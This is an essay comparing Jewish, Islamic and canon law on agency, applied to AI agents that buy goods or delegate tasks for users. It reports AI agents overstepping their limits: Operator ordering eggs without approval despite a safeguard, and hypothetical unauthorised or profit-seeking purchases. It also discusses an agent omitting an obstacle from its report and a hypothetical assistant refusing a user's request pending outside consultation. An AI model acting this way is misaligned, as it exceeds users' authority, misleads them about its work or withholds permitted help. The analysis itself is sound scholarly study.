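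Canons 41 and 42 concern an executor, someone who only has to carry out an authority's decision. For example, a priest might have to put into effect a dispensation granted to a couple. Under canon 42 he must follow his mandate, and the execution is invalid if he fails to meet its essential conditions or observe the substantial form of the procedure. If he makes a mistake, canon 45 lets him carry out the decision again.

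Under Canon 41, an executor can't refuse to carry out a decision merely because he would have decided differently. He may refuse if the decision is clearly null, if its conditions are unmet, or if there is some other grave reason. But if circumstances make the timing seem wrong, perhaps because a couple have quarrelled and put off their wedding, he must suspend the execution and immediately inform the authority that made the decision.

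Rule 10 of Boniface VIII's rules of law treats ratification as equivalent to a mandate and dates it back to the original act, much as the Majalla does. Under rule 9, a person can ratify only an act done in his name. These are general maxims, though, and they don't necessarily validate a delegate's act that canon 133 treats as never having happened.

### The flour, case by case

Canonical delegates don't buy flour, so the canonical answers here are analogies from canon 133 and the two rules on ratification.

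| What the AI agent does | Jewish law | Islamic law | Canon law, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pays $1.80 a kilo | Binds the baker, who saves $20 | Same | Same |
| (b) Pays $2.20 a kilo | Void if the seller knew of the agency; otherwise the agent must make good the $20 | Majalla: the flour is the agent's. AAOIFI: the baker may keep it or reject it | No effect on the baker if the price limit defines the task |
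| (c) Buys barley flour | Void if the seller knew; otherwise the agent bears a loss and the baker takes a gain | Majalla: the agent takes the gain or loss. AAOIFI: the baker may keep it or reject it | The baker takes neither gain nor loss |
| (d) Buys 200 kg and resells half | The baker usually keeps 100 kg and $200 | The schools disagree | The first 100 kg binds her; the rest needs ratification |

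In case (b), the compensation under AAOIFI's standard depends on the market price. If flour is selling for $2.10 and the baker keeps what the agent bought, he owes her ten cents a kilo, or $10. If it is selling for $1.90, he owes her $30, although she had been willing to pay $2. If it is selling for $2.20, he owes nothing under this rule, but she can still refuse the flour. By analogy with canon law, one could also argue that the price is only the manner of buying. The wording "Buy flour, provided that it costs no more than $2" would rule out that argument.

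In case (c), suppose the barley flour falls in value from $200 to $150. Maimonides would have the agent pay the baker $50. If the flour rises to $260, the baker keeps the extra $60. Under the Majalla, she gets her $200 back either way, and the agent keeps the $60 gain or bears the $50 loss. AAOIFI's standard is less predictable because the baker can choose whether to keep the flour. This gives her a reason to wait and watch the price, which seems unfair to whoever has to take the flour if she refuses it.

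Case (d) is nearly the same as Urwa's. The *Hidaya*, al-Marghinani's twelfth-century Hanafi handbook, discusses an agent who is sent to buy ten measures of meat for a dirham and gets twenty for that price. Abu Hanifa ruled that the principal takes ten for half a dirham. On that view, the baker owns 100 kg, for which she has paid $100, and the agent owns the rest and owes her the other $100. When he resells his half for $200, he can repay her and keep $100. According to the *Hidaya*, Abu Hanifa's two students gave the principal all the meat. On their view, the resale is a fuduli's sale, so the baker can approve it and take the $200, or refuse and recover the flour. A Shafi'i jurist would probably also give her all 200 kg, but would treat the resale as void.

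Maimonides sometimes reaches the same figures as Abu Hanifa by different reasoning. Suppose flour sells at a fixed price of $2 per kg and the wholesaler adds the second 100 kg for free. Agent and principal share the extra equally, so if the resale is valid, each gets $100 from it. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained that they share it because nobody knows which of them the seller meant to favour. On his reasoning, the baker should probably take everything, since few wholesalers mean to favour software. If the price wasn't fixed, Maimonides gives the baker the whole benefit anyway.

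Several of these answers depend on the agent being able to own flour or pay for it, and an AI agent can do neither. If the Majalla leaves the barley flour with a software agent, either the sale has no buyer or somebody else must take the agent's place.

Maimonides' distinction between open and hidden agency is also hard to apply to online shopping. He protects a seller who thought the agent was buying for himself. But when an AI agent orders through the baker's account, the wholesaler sees her name and assumes she placed the order. The wholesaler had no chance to ask about an agent's instructions, so the reason for cancelling an open agent's sale doesn't apply to him. He also didn't rely on the AI agent as a buyer in its own right. His best argument is that he relied on the baker's account.

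### The eggs from Operator

Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, bought the $31.43 carton of eggs that Riedl and Desai cite. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, reported the purchase in February 2025. He had asked Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered, and it ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart without his final approval. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before submitting an order, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

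Fowler had asked Operator to search for eggs, and it bought them, which would have been a departure from his instructions even at $3. By analogy with canon 133, buying was a different matter from searching, not a different manner of searching. A Hanafi jurist would probably compare Operator to a fuduli, which would leave Fowler free to accept or refuse the eggs. Maimonides' rule against disregarding instructions would also protect him, at least against the agent. It is harder to say whether the shop had to take the eggs back, because the order came from Fowler's own account.

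### When to go ahead and when to ask

None of these rules requires an agent to ask before paying $1.80 instead of $2. The baker's instruction implies that cheaper is better, and the seller might withdraw the offer while the agent waits for an answer.

Distance used to be a good reason for allowing more than that. If Urwa had consulted Muhammad from the market, he might have lost his buyer. An AI agent can message its user in a second, which weakens the case for acting alone, but the user's attention is still limited. A baker who gets twenty requests about one sack of flour will start approving them without reading, and the requests will no longer protect anyone. The AI agent should ask only about choices the baker would want to make herself.

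A change in the kind of goods is usually one of these. Barley flour might be cheaper and rising in value, but it makes poor white bread, and the baker may have promised two hundred white loaves by Friday. The agent who sold half the land similarly overlooked the trouble of extra deeds. An AI agent with access to the baker's email might find Friday's order, but it would still have to guess how much she would mind the substitution.

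Some practitioners judge a departure by its outcome. Islamic Finance News' *Situations where the appointed agent oversteps the mandate* treats a breach that benefited the principal as condoned, although it also stresses the agent's sincerity. But the agent has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, so judging by outcome rewards him for gambling if he bought barley on a hunch and the price went up.

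Maimonides discourages such gambling by giving the profit to the principal. This wouldn't deter an AI agent, which has no use for the profit. The company that trains it may have to deter it instead, for example by marking unauthorised purchases during training as failures even when they make money. Otherwise the agent might learn that breaking an instruction is acceptable when doing so makes a profit.

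An AI agent could use Ibn al-Humam's idea of a suspended contract to secure a bargain without deciding for the principal. It could reserve the 200 kg with free cancellation and then ask the baker whether she wants it. This works for reservations and refundable orders, but it wouldn't have worked for the resale, because the buyer might have used the flour before the baker answered.

Approval, before or after the event, also depends on the AI agent reporting what happened. Muhammad could bless Urwa's deal because Urwa told him about it. An AI agent that doesn't mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, might break no instruction, but it can leave a user believing a job is finished when it isn't.

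Under Maimonides' rule, a principal whose agent simply fails to buy the wheat may complain but has no claim for money. Canon 41 is a better model here, because it requires an executor who decides not to act to report this at once. If the mill has run out of wheat flour, the baker needs to know while she still has time to call another mill.

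## Sub-agents and acts that cannot be delegated

When the mill runs out of wheat flour, the baker's AI agent might pass the search for another mill to a second AI agent, which then passes the delivery to a third. The baker appointed only the first. All three legal traditions limit how far agents can pass on a task like this. They also recognise acts that nobody can do for someone else.

### Jewish law: "deliver" and "you deliver"

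The main Talmudic discussion of sub-delegation, at Gittin 29, concerns bills of divorce. In the Mishnah, as reproduced in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics, an agent who falls ill on the way to the wife may send the document with someone else. But if the husband also asked him to collect an item from her, the agent can't send a substitute, because the husband presumably doesn't want his property held by someone he didn't choose.

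According to an early teaching, an agent may send a bill of divorce with another person if the husband said, "Deliver this bill of divorce to my wife," but not if he said, "You deliver it." Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel disagreed, holding that the agent can't appoint another agent in either case.

This made the Mishnah's mention of illness puzzling. If the husband said "deliver", even a healthy agent could pass the document to a substitute, and if he said "you deliver", apparently even a sick agent couldn't. The rabbis suggested that "deliver" might allow a substitute only in illness, that illness might override "you deliver", or that Rabban Shimon might make an exception for illness. In each suggestion, illness is a reason to think the husband would accept a substitute.

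Reish Lakish compared the item the husband wanted back to a borrowed object, which the borrower may not lend to anyone else. Rabbi Yohanan replied that even schoolchildren knew that. He thought the Mishnah was also teaching that handing the task to someone else against the husband's wishes might invalidate the divorce itself, as if the husband had said to divorce her only in the house and the agent had done it in the attic.

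Another Mishnah seemed to forbid agents from passing on their task at all. If a husband tells three people to write a bill of divorce and give it to his wife, they have to do it themselves. Abaye explained that the husband would be embarrassed if more people knew. Rava explained that the three had received "mere words", an instruction to write a bill rather than a finished bill they could hand on, and an agent can't pass mere words to another agent. The two explanations lead to different rules for a deed of gift. Nobody is embarrassed to have a stranger write one, so Abaye's reason would let the agents pass on the job, while Rava's would not.

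By analogy, Rava's rule is a serious obstacle for AI agents, because they usually hand tasks to each other in words alone. If the user has approved a final order for a particular desk, the AI agent holds something like the finished bill of divorce, and another AI agent could take the order to the shop. If the user has only said "find me a desk", the AI agent that received the instruction cannot delegate it.

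The husband's worry about his property also has a modern equivalent. A user who lets an AI agent search his email for an invoice hasn't agreed to let another company's software read his email.

In a later case before Rava, a husband had told his agent to wait thirty days before delivering a bill of divorce, but the agent then found he would be unable to deliver it. Rava told him to transfer his task to the court, which would appoint a new agent after the thirty days. Rava's colleagues asked how the court would know that the couple hadn't made up in the meantime. Rava was embarrassed until it turned out that the couple were only betrothed. He then argued that the worry applied only to married couples. The same problem arises when AI agents queue tasks for one another, since the user may tell the first agent that he has changed his mind while the last one is about to act.

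### Islamic law: whose judgment the principal chose

Under Article 1466 of the Majalla, a wakil can't appoint another wakil for the same business unless the principal has permitted it or has told him to do as he thinks fit. In the *Hidaya*, al-Marghinani explains that the principal accepted this agent's judgment, and people's judgments differ.

According to the *Hidaya*, if a sub-agent makes the contract while the agent is present, it is valid even without the principal's permission, because the agent's judgment has gone into it. It is also valid if the agent is absent but fixed the price beforehand, since the price is the main thing that needed judgment.

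Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists more readily infer permission that the principal didn't express. They generally let an agent use others for work that a person of his standing wouldn't do himself, or that is too much for one person. For example, a distinguished scholar whose friend asks him to sell a donkey may send someone else to sell it at the market.

Software has no dignity to protect, but it may lack access to a particular shop or payment system, and it would be fair to assume that a user who knew this expected the software to get some help. The Hanafi exceptions are more useful. The baker's AI agent still uses its own judgment if it has other AI agents collect quotes and then approves one of the quotes itself, or if it tells another AI agent to buy at $1.90 a kilo. But if it lets another AI agent agree on any price up to the baker's limit, it has handed over the judgment that she relied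 on, and it would need her permission.

### Canon law: a ladder of permissions

In the Vatican's text, canon 137 sets out how far a delegate can pass on executive power, such as the power to grant dispensations:

- If the Apostolic See (the pope and his central offices) delegated the power, the delegate may pass it on for one act or for all cases, unless the grant forbids this or he was chosen for his personal qualifications.
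- If a bishop, or someone else whose power comes with an office, delegated it for all cases, the delegate may pass on individual cases only.
- If such a person delegated it for one act or for certain acts, the delegate needs an express grant to pass on anything.
- Someone who holds power by sub-delegation can't pass it on again without an express grant from the one delegating.

A priest whom the bishop has authorised to handle every marriage dispensation in the parish may ask a colleague to handle one couple's dispensation, but the colleague can't pass it on to a third priest. A priest authorised for only one couple must handle their dispensation himself.

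If these rules on sub-delegation applied to AI agents, a user's standing travel assistant could pass a hotel booking to another agent, which would have to make the booking itself. An agent appointed only to book that hotel couldn't pass the task on. Software could easily check these limits, because it would only need to count handovers and look for an express grant. The limits would be inconvenient for long tasks, but a user could allow a longer chain in advance.

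The exception for personal qualifications also seems relevant. A user may pay extra for a strong AI model because he wants it to do the negotiating. If it passes the negotiation to a cheaper model, he doesn't get what he chose. Delegating to a second copy of the same model is a harder case. The copy has the same abilities, so al-Marghinani's worry about different judgments mostly doesn't apply, but it may lack information the user gave the first copy.

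A user can also appoint several AI agents directly. Under Canon 140, each of several delegates is presumed able to act alone, and the first to start excludes the others unless he is prevented from continuing or doesn't want to. Under Article 1465 of the Majalla, agents appointed together must generally act together, though one of them may repay a debt or return a deposit alone. If two AI agents are trying to book a restaurant table, the canonical rule is more practical, as long as each can see whether the other has started. A user selling a house might prefer the Majalla's requirement that agents act together.

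### Whose agent is the last one?

The rabbis asked whether an agent's agent could appoint yet another agent. They concluded that he could, because the Mishnah refers to the "final" agent rather than the "second", which implies that there can be more than two. Rav Ashi ruled that if the first agent dies, all the later ones lose their authority, since they act through him. His son, Mar bar Rav Ashi, dismissed this as a view from his father's youth. He held that all the agents get their authority from the husband, so the first agent's death does not affect the others.

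The Majalla's rule matches the son's view. A sub-agent appointed with the principal's permission is the principal's own agent, and he keeps his authority even if the first agent dies or is dismissed.

Under either rule, if software can be an agent at all, the last AI agent in a properly authorised chain would be the user's agent, even if the user had never heard of it. Rav Ashi's rejected view may be safer for software, because under it, stopping the first AI agent would also stop every AI agent it had recruited.

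However, some AI agents in the conversation are outside the chain of delegation. If the user's AI agent asks a hotel's AI agent for its rates, the hotel's agent is acting for the hotel. Sub-delegation begins when the user's agent lets the hotel's agent choose something for the user, such as which room to take. The hotel's agent would then be acting for both sides, as in the self-dealing that the Majalla forbids.

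If one agent in a chain delegates without permission, the agents after it have no authority from the principal. In Hanafi law, each of them is at best a fuduli (someone who acts for another without authority), whose contract takes effect only if the principal approves it. Canon 131 puts the burden of proof on the person who claims to be a delegate, so the last AI agent might have to prove every earlier delegation.

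The Mishnah solves a similar problem. An agent who brings a bill of divorce from overseas has to testify that he saw it written and signed. If he falls ill, he gives this testimony in court, and the court appoints his replacement. The last agent then needs to say only, "I am an agent of the court." A payment company could similarly check each handover when it happens and issue a new credential, so the shop would have to check only the latest one.

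### Why nobody can wear tefillin for someone else

Isaiah di Trani, a thirteenth-century Italian rabbi known for his commentary *Tosafot Rid*, asked whether, if a person's agent is like himself, a man could send someone to perform his religious duties. His examples were telling another man to sit for him in a sukkah, the temporary hut in which Jews eat during the festival of Sukkot, or to put on tefillin for him. Tefillin are small leather boxes containing biblical verses, which a man straps to his arm and head for weekday morning prayer.

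Isaiah answered that God had commanded the man to do these things with his own body, so he couldn't fulfil the duty while doing nothing. Divorce is different because the husband is still the one who divorces, and the bill names him, not the agent: "I, so-and-so, have divorced so-and-so". A woman betrothed through an agent likewise becomes the principal's wife. A man can also have an agent build his sukkah, as long as he sits in it himself.

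The passage survives in the *Ketzot HaChoshen*, a commentary on Jewish civil law by Aryeh Leib Heller, a Galician rabbi of the late eighteenth century. Heller was not satisfied with the explanation that agency fails because the sender does nothing. The sender also does nothing when an agent commits a wrong, yet the Talmud needed a special reason to exclude wrongs from agency. This implies that agency would otherwise have covered them, so the sender's inactivity can't be what makes agency fail.

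Heller's own explanation is that the law can ascribe an agent's act to the sender, but not the agent's body. When an agent straps on tefillin, the law can treat the strapping as the sender's act, but the boxes are still on the agent's head, not the sender's. In a divorce, handing over the bill completes the act, so nothing more is needed once the law ascribes the handing over to the husband.

He supports this with a case from the Talmud. A husband can annul some of his wife's vows when he hears them, and the Talmud asks whether he can appoint someone to do it for him. Asher ben Yehiel commented that the appointed man's hearing doesn't count as the husband's, because hearing is something that happens to a person and agency covers only things a person does.

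Heller's account seems to me­rit more attention from people who use AI agents than the tefillin example suggests.

Suppose a landlord emails a tenant that the rent will go up in March, and the tenant's AI agent reads and files the email without telling the tenant. Secular agency law often treats a principal as knowing what a human agent knows. On Asher's reasoning, the AI agent could reply to the landlord for the tenant, but its reading of the email wouldn't count as the tenant having read it.

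Isaiah's explanation helps with personal duties outside religion. A man who has missed his sister's wedding can have an AI agent order her flowers, because she only needs to receive them. If the agent writes and sends his apology without his reading it, he hasn't apologised, because the point was for him to do so himself.

### Prayer, alms and pilgrimage

Islamic law lets an agent handle most transactions, including sales, leases, marriages and the payment of debts. Delegating worship is more restricted. The *Hidaya* divides worship into acts that require money, acts that require bodily effort and acts that require both.

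An agent may pay zakat, the yearly alms that Muslims owe, because the poor benefit from the money whoever hands it over. Nobody can pray another person's daily prayers, because their purpose is for the worshipper himself to make the effort.

The pilgrimage to Mecca requires both money and physical effort. In a well-known hadith, a woman tells Muhammad that her father is too old to sit steadily on a camel and asks whether she may make the pilgrimage for him. He says yes. Hanafi jurists therefore allow a substitute for someone who can't travel, but not for someone who is able to go and would rather not. If the person who couldn't travel recovers, he has to go himself.

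The schools disagree about how far the permission extends. Malik held that a living person can't discharge the duty through a substitute. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists accept a substitute only if he has already made his own pilgrimage, while Hanafis prefer this but don't require it. Jurists also dispute whose pilgrimage it is. In the prevailing Hanafi view, it belongs to the person who sent the substitute. Al-Shaybani reportedly thought that it belonged to the traveller and that the sender earned the reward for paying.

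By analogy, an AI agent could calculate a user's zakat and send the money, and the user would still be the giver, but it couldn't pray for him. Nor could a robot circle the Kaaba on behalf of a sick man, because even the most lenient school requires the substitute to be a Muslim who performs the rites as worship.

### Judges appointed for one case

Canon law also limits the delegation of some public powers. Under canon 135, a lawmaker below the Church's supreme authority can't validly delegate the power to make laws unless the law explicitly allows it. Judges can't delegate judicial power "except to perform acts preparatory to some decree or sentence". A judge may therefore have someone else collect evidence, but he has to decide the case himself.

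It is less clear whether the canon also restricts the bishop, from whom the diocesan judges get their power. In 2021, a special court was set up to try one man. His lawyers argued that its judgment was void because the bishop couldn't delegate judicial power. In October 2023, the Roman Rota, a papal appeal court, upheld the bishop's power to appoint judges for a single case. *La delegación de la potestad judicial por parte del obispo diocesano* (Roca, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides.

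Roca thinks the best argument for the Rota's answer is that canons 1495 and 1512 mention delegated judges in rules written mainly for diocesan courts. These references would make no sense if a bishop couldn't appoint such judges. The Rota also relied on canon 18, which requires a strict reading of laws that restrict rights. Roca rejects this argument because a bishop's judicial power belongs to his office and isn't a personal right.

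One argument against this kind of delegation is that the 1917 Code expressly allowed it and the 1983 Code doesn't, which suggests that the legislator meant to end it. Roca gives this argument as much weight as the one from canons 1495 and 1512. She finds the claim that the power to decide is indivisible less persuasive, since the pope can delegate that power.

Roca concludes that current law permits the Rota's answer but that a wider reading, which includes the rights of the accused, should rule it out. She objects to choosing a judge for one person after the alleged offence. The Rota had pointed out that an outside judge spares priests from trying a colleague from their own diocese. Roca replies that a bishop could get the same benefit by permanently sending all such cases to another diocese's court.

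She also points out that whoever selects the relevant facts influences the judgment, so preparing a case is indirectly decisive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to let AI prepare cases but not decide them.

### Catholic sources on leaving decisions to AI

The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), issued as Decree DCCII, reserves certain decisions for humans. Article 12 allows the city state's courts to use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to research case law and legal scholarship. Only the magistrate may decide what the law means, what the evidence proves and what measure to adopt. In administrative procedures, article 10 limits AI to a supporting role and makes the human being solely responsible for the result.

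The decree binds the city state's offices and courts, along with their staff and contractors. It isn't part of the canon law that governs Catholics elsewhere. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reports that Pope Leo XIV hasn't indicated any plan to revise universal canon law because of AI. The site expects pressure to come from diocesan tribunals, which have few staff and must write a great deal about marriage cases. Witnesses must also testify in their own words, and some Vatican officials think AI could end the use of written questionnaires because a tribunal can no longer be confident that a witness wrote the answers.

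Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y potestas regiminis*, uses the decree as an analogy for the Church as a whole. He argues that an office-holder exercises governing power in Christ's name and must do so personally. Canonical equity, which he describes as justice tempered by mercy, requires the judge to consider whether a rule should bind this person in these circumstances. A judge must also reach moral certainty, an inner conviction that excludes reasonable doubt, and Ramos-Zaga thinks no calculation of probabilities can replace it. AI may therefore help with research and analysis, but a human must make the decision.

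Under canon 124, an act is valid only if it has its essential elements. Ramos-Zaga therefore thinks a judgment might be void if software effectively decided the case and the judge merely signed it, much as a marriage is void when someone says the vows without meaning them.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published in January 2025, is more general and treats intelligence as part of how God created human beings in his image. In *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) summarises the note's starting point as that AI is a tool that performs tasks but doesn't think. Ramos-Zaga relies on paragraph 94 of the note, which says that a person should not be equated with a set of data and warns against using past behaviour to deny someone the chance to change.

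He also cites Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (15 May 2026), which contrasts AI's learning, a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, with human growth through decisions, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity. According to the encyclical, an algorithm's error is something to correct, while a person's can begin a profound change.

Neither the decree nor Ramos-Zaga's article addresses AI agents that act for private users. The passages he cites from the note and the encyclical are about how people grow and how institutions should judge them, so they don't settle whether someone may let software buy his flour.

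### Testing the case for a human reserve

Ramos-Zaga argues, roughly, that humans must make governing decisions themselves because these decisions require conscience and mercy, AI has neither, and a decision made without them isn't valid.

The claim about conscience is convincing, at most, for decisions that involve discretion. Ramos-Zaga cites Thomas Aquinas's observation that no human wisdom can foresee every case, so somebody needs the power to make exceptions. Releasing a man from a vow requires judgment about whether to make an exception, but issuing a copy of a baptism certificate doesn't.

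His account of what AI lacks is partly out of date. Current AI models can suggest an exception to a norm for an unusual case and give reasons for it, sometimes good ones, whereas he says that algorithms follow fixed rules and can't adapt a norm in this way. Better performance wouldn't settle whether these models have a conscience, and the encyclical's remarks about error don't settle it either. A judge has to recognise that the accused might change, but it isn't obvious that only someone who can change in the same way could recognise this.

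The claim about validity is hard to apply. Ramos-Zaga says an act is defective even if AI only helped to determine the decision, yet he allows AI to supply analysis while the judge deliberates. A good memo from a human clerk also helps to determine decisions, and nobody considers the decisions void for that reason. He is also inconsistent about who has the burden of proof. In one passage the person defending the act has to show that the use of AI was authorised, and in another the person challenging it has to show that AI made the decision.

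Even if every premise were true, a signature wouldn't show that the judge had deliberated. Ramos-Zaga himself cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when people have enough information to question it. A tribunal could reduce the risk by having the judge write down a provisional view before seeing the AI's analysis, though the AI would then save less time.

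Much of his argument also depends on the judge's office rather than on the judge being human. Neither software nor a wise parishioner can decide a case for the bishop's court, because neither holds the office. This is a solid reason to keep AI from judging Church cases, but it doesn't apply to private errands, where the user holds no office and may appoint almost anyone.

The decree's rule that a human being always answers for what the AI did extends to private users more easily than the rest of the decree. But a person can answer for a decision without having made it. The master who authorised a slave to trade owed the resulting debts without approving each sale, and a user could likewise answer for an AI agent's purchases without choosing each item.

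## Instructions to do wrong

Suppose the baker finds a rival's password and tells her AI agent to steal from him by logging in to his account at the mill and spending his $500 credit on flour for her. An agent's act normally counts as the principal's, but if she had sent an employee to do this, a rabbinic court would have treated the employee, not the baker, as the thief.

### No agent for wrongdoing

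The rule behind this comes up at Kiddushin 42b, where the rabbis quote a Mishnah about fire. Under that Mishnah, a man who sends fire with a deaf-mute, an "imbecile" or a minor is exempt in human courts for the damage but liable under the laws of Heaven. If he sends it with a competent person, that person is liable.

In the Soncino Babylonian Talmud's *Kiddushin*, the rabbis ask why, if a person's agent is like himself, the sender goes free in the second case. They answer that there is no agent for wrongdoing, because when a master and his pupil give conflicting orders, people should obey the master. Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5* explains that the master is God, who forbids the damage. The agent should therefore have ignored the man who sent him.

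Isaiah di Trani thought nobody had ever supposed that an intelligent agent could escape responsibility by saying he was following orders. According to Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia 10a-b* (2016), he thought the only open question was whether the sender was responsible as well. The argument about master and pupil is weaker on that question, because it shows that the employee should have refused but doesn't excuse the baker for asking. Joshua Falk addressed this by suggesting that a sender can say he never expected the agent to obey him over God. That is plausible if the sender made an angry remark, but much less so if he hired a professional thief, and some authorities made an exception for agents known to commit such offences.

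The sender is still morally at fault. Nevins quotes Maimonides on a man who tells another to break someone's dishes and assures him he won't have to pay. The man who breaks them does have to pay, but Maimonides calls the sender a wicked man and a partner in the sin, because he made a blind man stumble and strengthened the hands of wrongdoers.

Abraham, in *Kiddushin, Chapter 2, 5783, Lecture 24*, distinguishes two complaints against a sender. One is that the offence is the sender's own, which would be agency. The other is that he led someone else into an offence, which is incitement. On the simple reading, Jewish law prohibits incitement only to idolatry.

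For a few wrongs, the Bible does make the sender liable. One is the misuse of Temple property, as with the householder's coin. Another is telling a slave or agent to use goods that one is looking after for someone else. Abraham also mentions the slaughter or sale of a stolen animal. The rabbis did not draw a general rule from these cases. They reasoned that when Scripture teaches the same unusual point in two places, the point applies only to those cases, since one statement would have been enough for a general rule.

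### The courtyard that steals

A person can acquire ownerless things that land in his courtyard, and some rabbis explained this by treating the courtyard as his agent. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* discusses a problem with this explanation. A thief must pay double if the stolen animal is found in his possession (Exodus 22:3), and an early teaching extends this to an animal found in his courtyard. Rashi describes a man who steals an animal by locking the gate after it has come in. If the courtyard is the man's agent, it has committed a theft for him, which contradicts the rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing.

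Ravina replied that the rule against such agency applies only when the agent is himself obligated, that is, subject to the prohibition. A courtyard has no obligations, so its owner is liable. The rabbis tested this on a man who tells a married woman or a slave to steal for him. The man is exempt, because the woman and the slave are themselves obligated not to steal. They control no property and so cannot pay at the time, but they must pay if the woman divorces or the slave gains his freedom.

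Rav Sama answered instead that the rule applies only when the agent can choose whether to carry out the errand. A courtyard cannot choose what people put in it, so its owner is liable.

Both tests make the owner of the courtyard liable, but the rabbis found two cases in which they give different results:

- A priest tells an ordinary Israelite to betroth a divorced woman for him. Biblical law forbids a priest to marry a divorced woman, but the Israelite could have married her himself.
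- A man tells a woman to round off the hair at a boy's temples. Biblical law forbids men to do this, but not women.

Ravina would hold the sender liable because neither agent is subject to the prohibition, but Rav Sama would exempt him because both agents could have refused.

The Tosafot, medieval commentators from France and Germany, noticed that the Israelite does break the ban on helping someone else to sin. They thought this didn't make him obligated in Ravina's sense, because he would have done nothing wrong by marrying the woman himself. They also pointed out that the choice of test could decide whether the betrothal takes effect. If the Israelite is the priest's agent, the woman is betrothed to the priest, and otherwise she isn't.

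An agent may also not know that he is doing wrong. The Tosafot discuss a thief who tells a watchman, "I have an ox in that man's house. Take it and look after it for me." The watchman leads the ox out and it dies. He was free to refuse, but he did not know that the ox was stolen, so the Tosafot compare him to a courtyard and hold the thief liable.

### Fire in a child's hands

The Mishnah about fire seems to contradict Ravina. Under his rule, a man who sends fire with a child should be as liable as the owner of the courtyard, because a child has no obligations. But the Mishnah exempts him in human courts.

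Abraham sets out the medieval answers. The Tosafot said that a child can't be an agent at all, so the sender can't be liable through agency. The Ritva, a Spanish rabbi of around 1300, thought the man in the Mishnah had only handed the child the fire and hadn't told him to burn anything. This implies that an explicit order might have made the man liable. The *Nimukei Yosef*, a later Spanish commentary, compares a child to a courtyard if he is too young to tell a pebble from a nut, because such a child doesn't really choose what he does.

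In the seventeenth century, Shabbatai ha-Kohen asked how a sender could be liable for a child's act when children can't be agents. Jacob Lorberbaum answered in the early nineteenth century that there are two kinds of agency. Ordinary agency makes a legal act valid, and the biblical words "you also" limit who can perform it. Agency for wrongdoing, where it exists, ascribes an offence and its punishment to the sender. It has its own biblical sources, so the usual exclusion of children and non-Jews doesn't apply.

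By analogy, the Tosafot's view implies that an AI agent that can't be a shaliach can't make its user liable as a principal either, so the baker would owe the $500 only under the laws of Heaven. On Lorberbaum's view, software could be unfit to buy flour for her and still make her liable if it steals flour. The Tosafot's view still has to account for the courtyard, which can't be a shaliach in the ordinary sense either. Perhaps a courtyard differs from a child because its owner controls it entirely. If so, software is closer to the courtyard.

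Even liability under the laws of Heaven may be more than a threat of divine punishment. Menachem Meiri, a Provençal scholar of around 1300, quoted an earlier authority who considered it a real debt that courts don't enforce. On this view, someone who doesn't pay it unlawfully holds another person's money and can't testify in court.

### Nevins's responsum

In his 2019 responsum, Nevins asks whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath. He also asks whether engineers should build Jewish ethical principles into autonomous systems, and whether a robot could perform a religious duty.

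He answers the question of liability by comparing machines to the courtyard. Punishing a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Machines have no obligations, so under Ravina's test the person who appointed the machine is liable. As he saw them then, machines also had no power to refuse, so that person is liable under Rav Sama's test too.

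That person might be the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user. Nevins would hold liable whoever is most responsible for the particular action, and expects that several people will sometimes have to share liability. Liability is fairly easy to assign in the baker's case, since the theft was her idea, but harder when a machine does damage that nobody ordered.

Nevins's Sabbath ruling is milder than his argument about crime would suggest. He rules that a Jew who asks a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath breaks only a rabbinic rule, which illness, frailty, human dignity or a religious need can override. His reason is that the machine gathers information and plans its own course, so the user's role is partly indirect. Here he says that such machines aren't mere tools, although his earlier argument treats AI as a tool. He could answer that the user is responsible in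 both cases and only the degree differs. But the baker's AI agent also plans its own course, and that hardly reduces her guilt for the theft.

On the second question, he reserves life-and-death decisions for humans. An autonomous weapon must not use lethal force against people without human direction. If a self-driving car can't avoid risking someone's life, it should put its own passengers first. He bases this on Rabbi Akiva's ruling that if two travellers in a desert have enough water for only one of them, the one who holds the water may drink it.

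Under Nevins's rule about middle steps, a robot may fetch someone's tefillin, but a person must perform the ritual. Nevins compares robots to the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, decided that a golem couldn't be one of the ten people required for public prayer.

Nevins thought his conclusions might need revising. He imagined an AI assistant that knows its user is an alcoholic and declines to drive him to a liquor store until it has consulted a relative or a doctor. He thought such machines might eventually count as full moral agents, responsible for their own conduct.

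### When an AI agent can refuse

Current AI models decline many requests, and the baker's AI agent might well refuse to use someone else's password, so the two tests may no longer agree. Nevins reads the Talmudic discussion as ultimately finding the tests compatible, but they give different results in the cases of the priest and the haircut. This did not affect his argument, because the machines he described failed both tests.

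| Who or what does the wrong | Ravina | Rav Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Competent adult told to steal | Sender exempt | Sender exempt |
| Courtyard with a stolen ox in it | Owner liable | Owner liable |
| Israelite who betroths a divorced woman for a priest | Sender liable | Sender exempt |
| AI agent that can't refuse (by analogy) | User liable | User liable |
| AI agent that can refuse but complies (by analogy) | User liable | User exempt |

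Under Ravina's test, the baker is liable for the $500 no matter how often her AI agent refuses other requests. Its training may cause those refusals, but the agent has no obligation under Jewish law. Moses Isserles adopted this test in a gloss that Nevins quotes, ruling that someone who isn't obligated can be an agent even for a transgression.

Under Rav Sama's test, she would not be liable, at least as a principal, if the AI agent could have refused. The AI agent has no money, so the rival might recover only whatever flour she still had. A burglar would then be better off using an advanced AI agent than a simple program, because he would be liable if he used a program that couldn't refuse.

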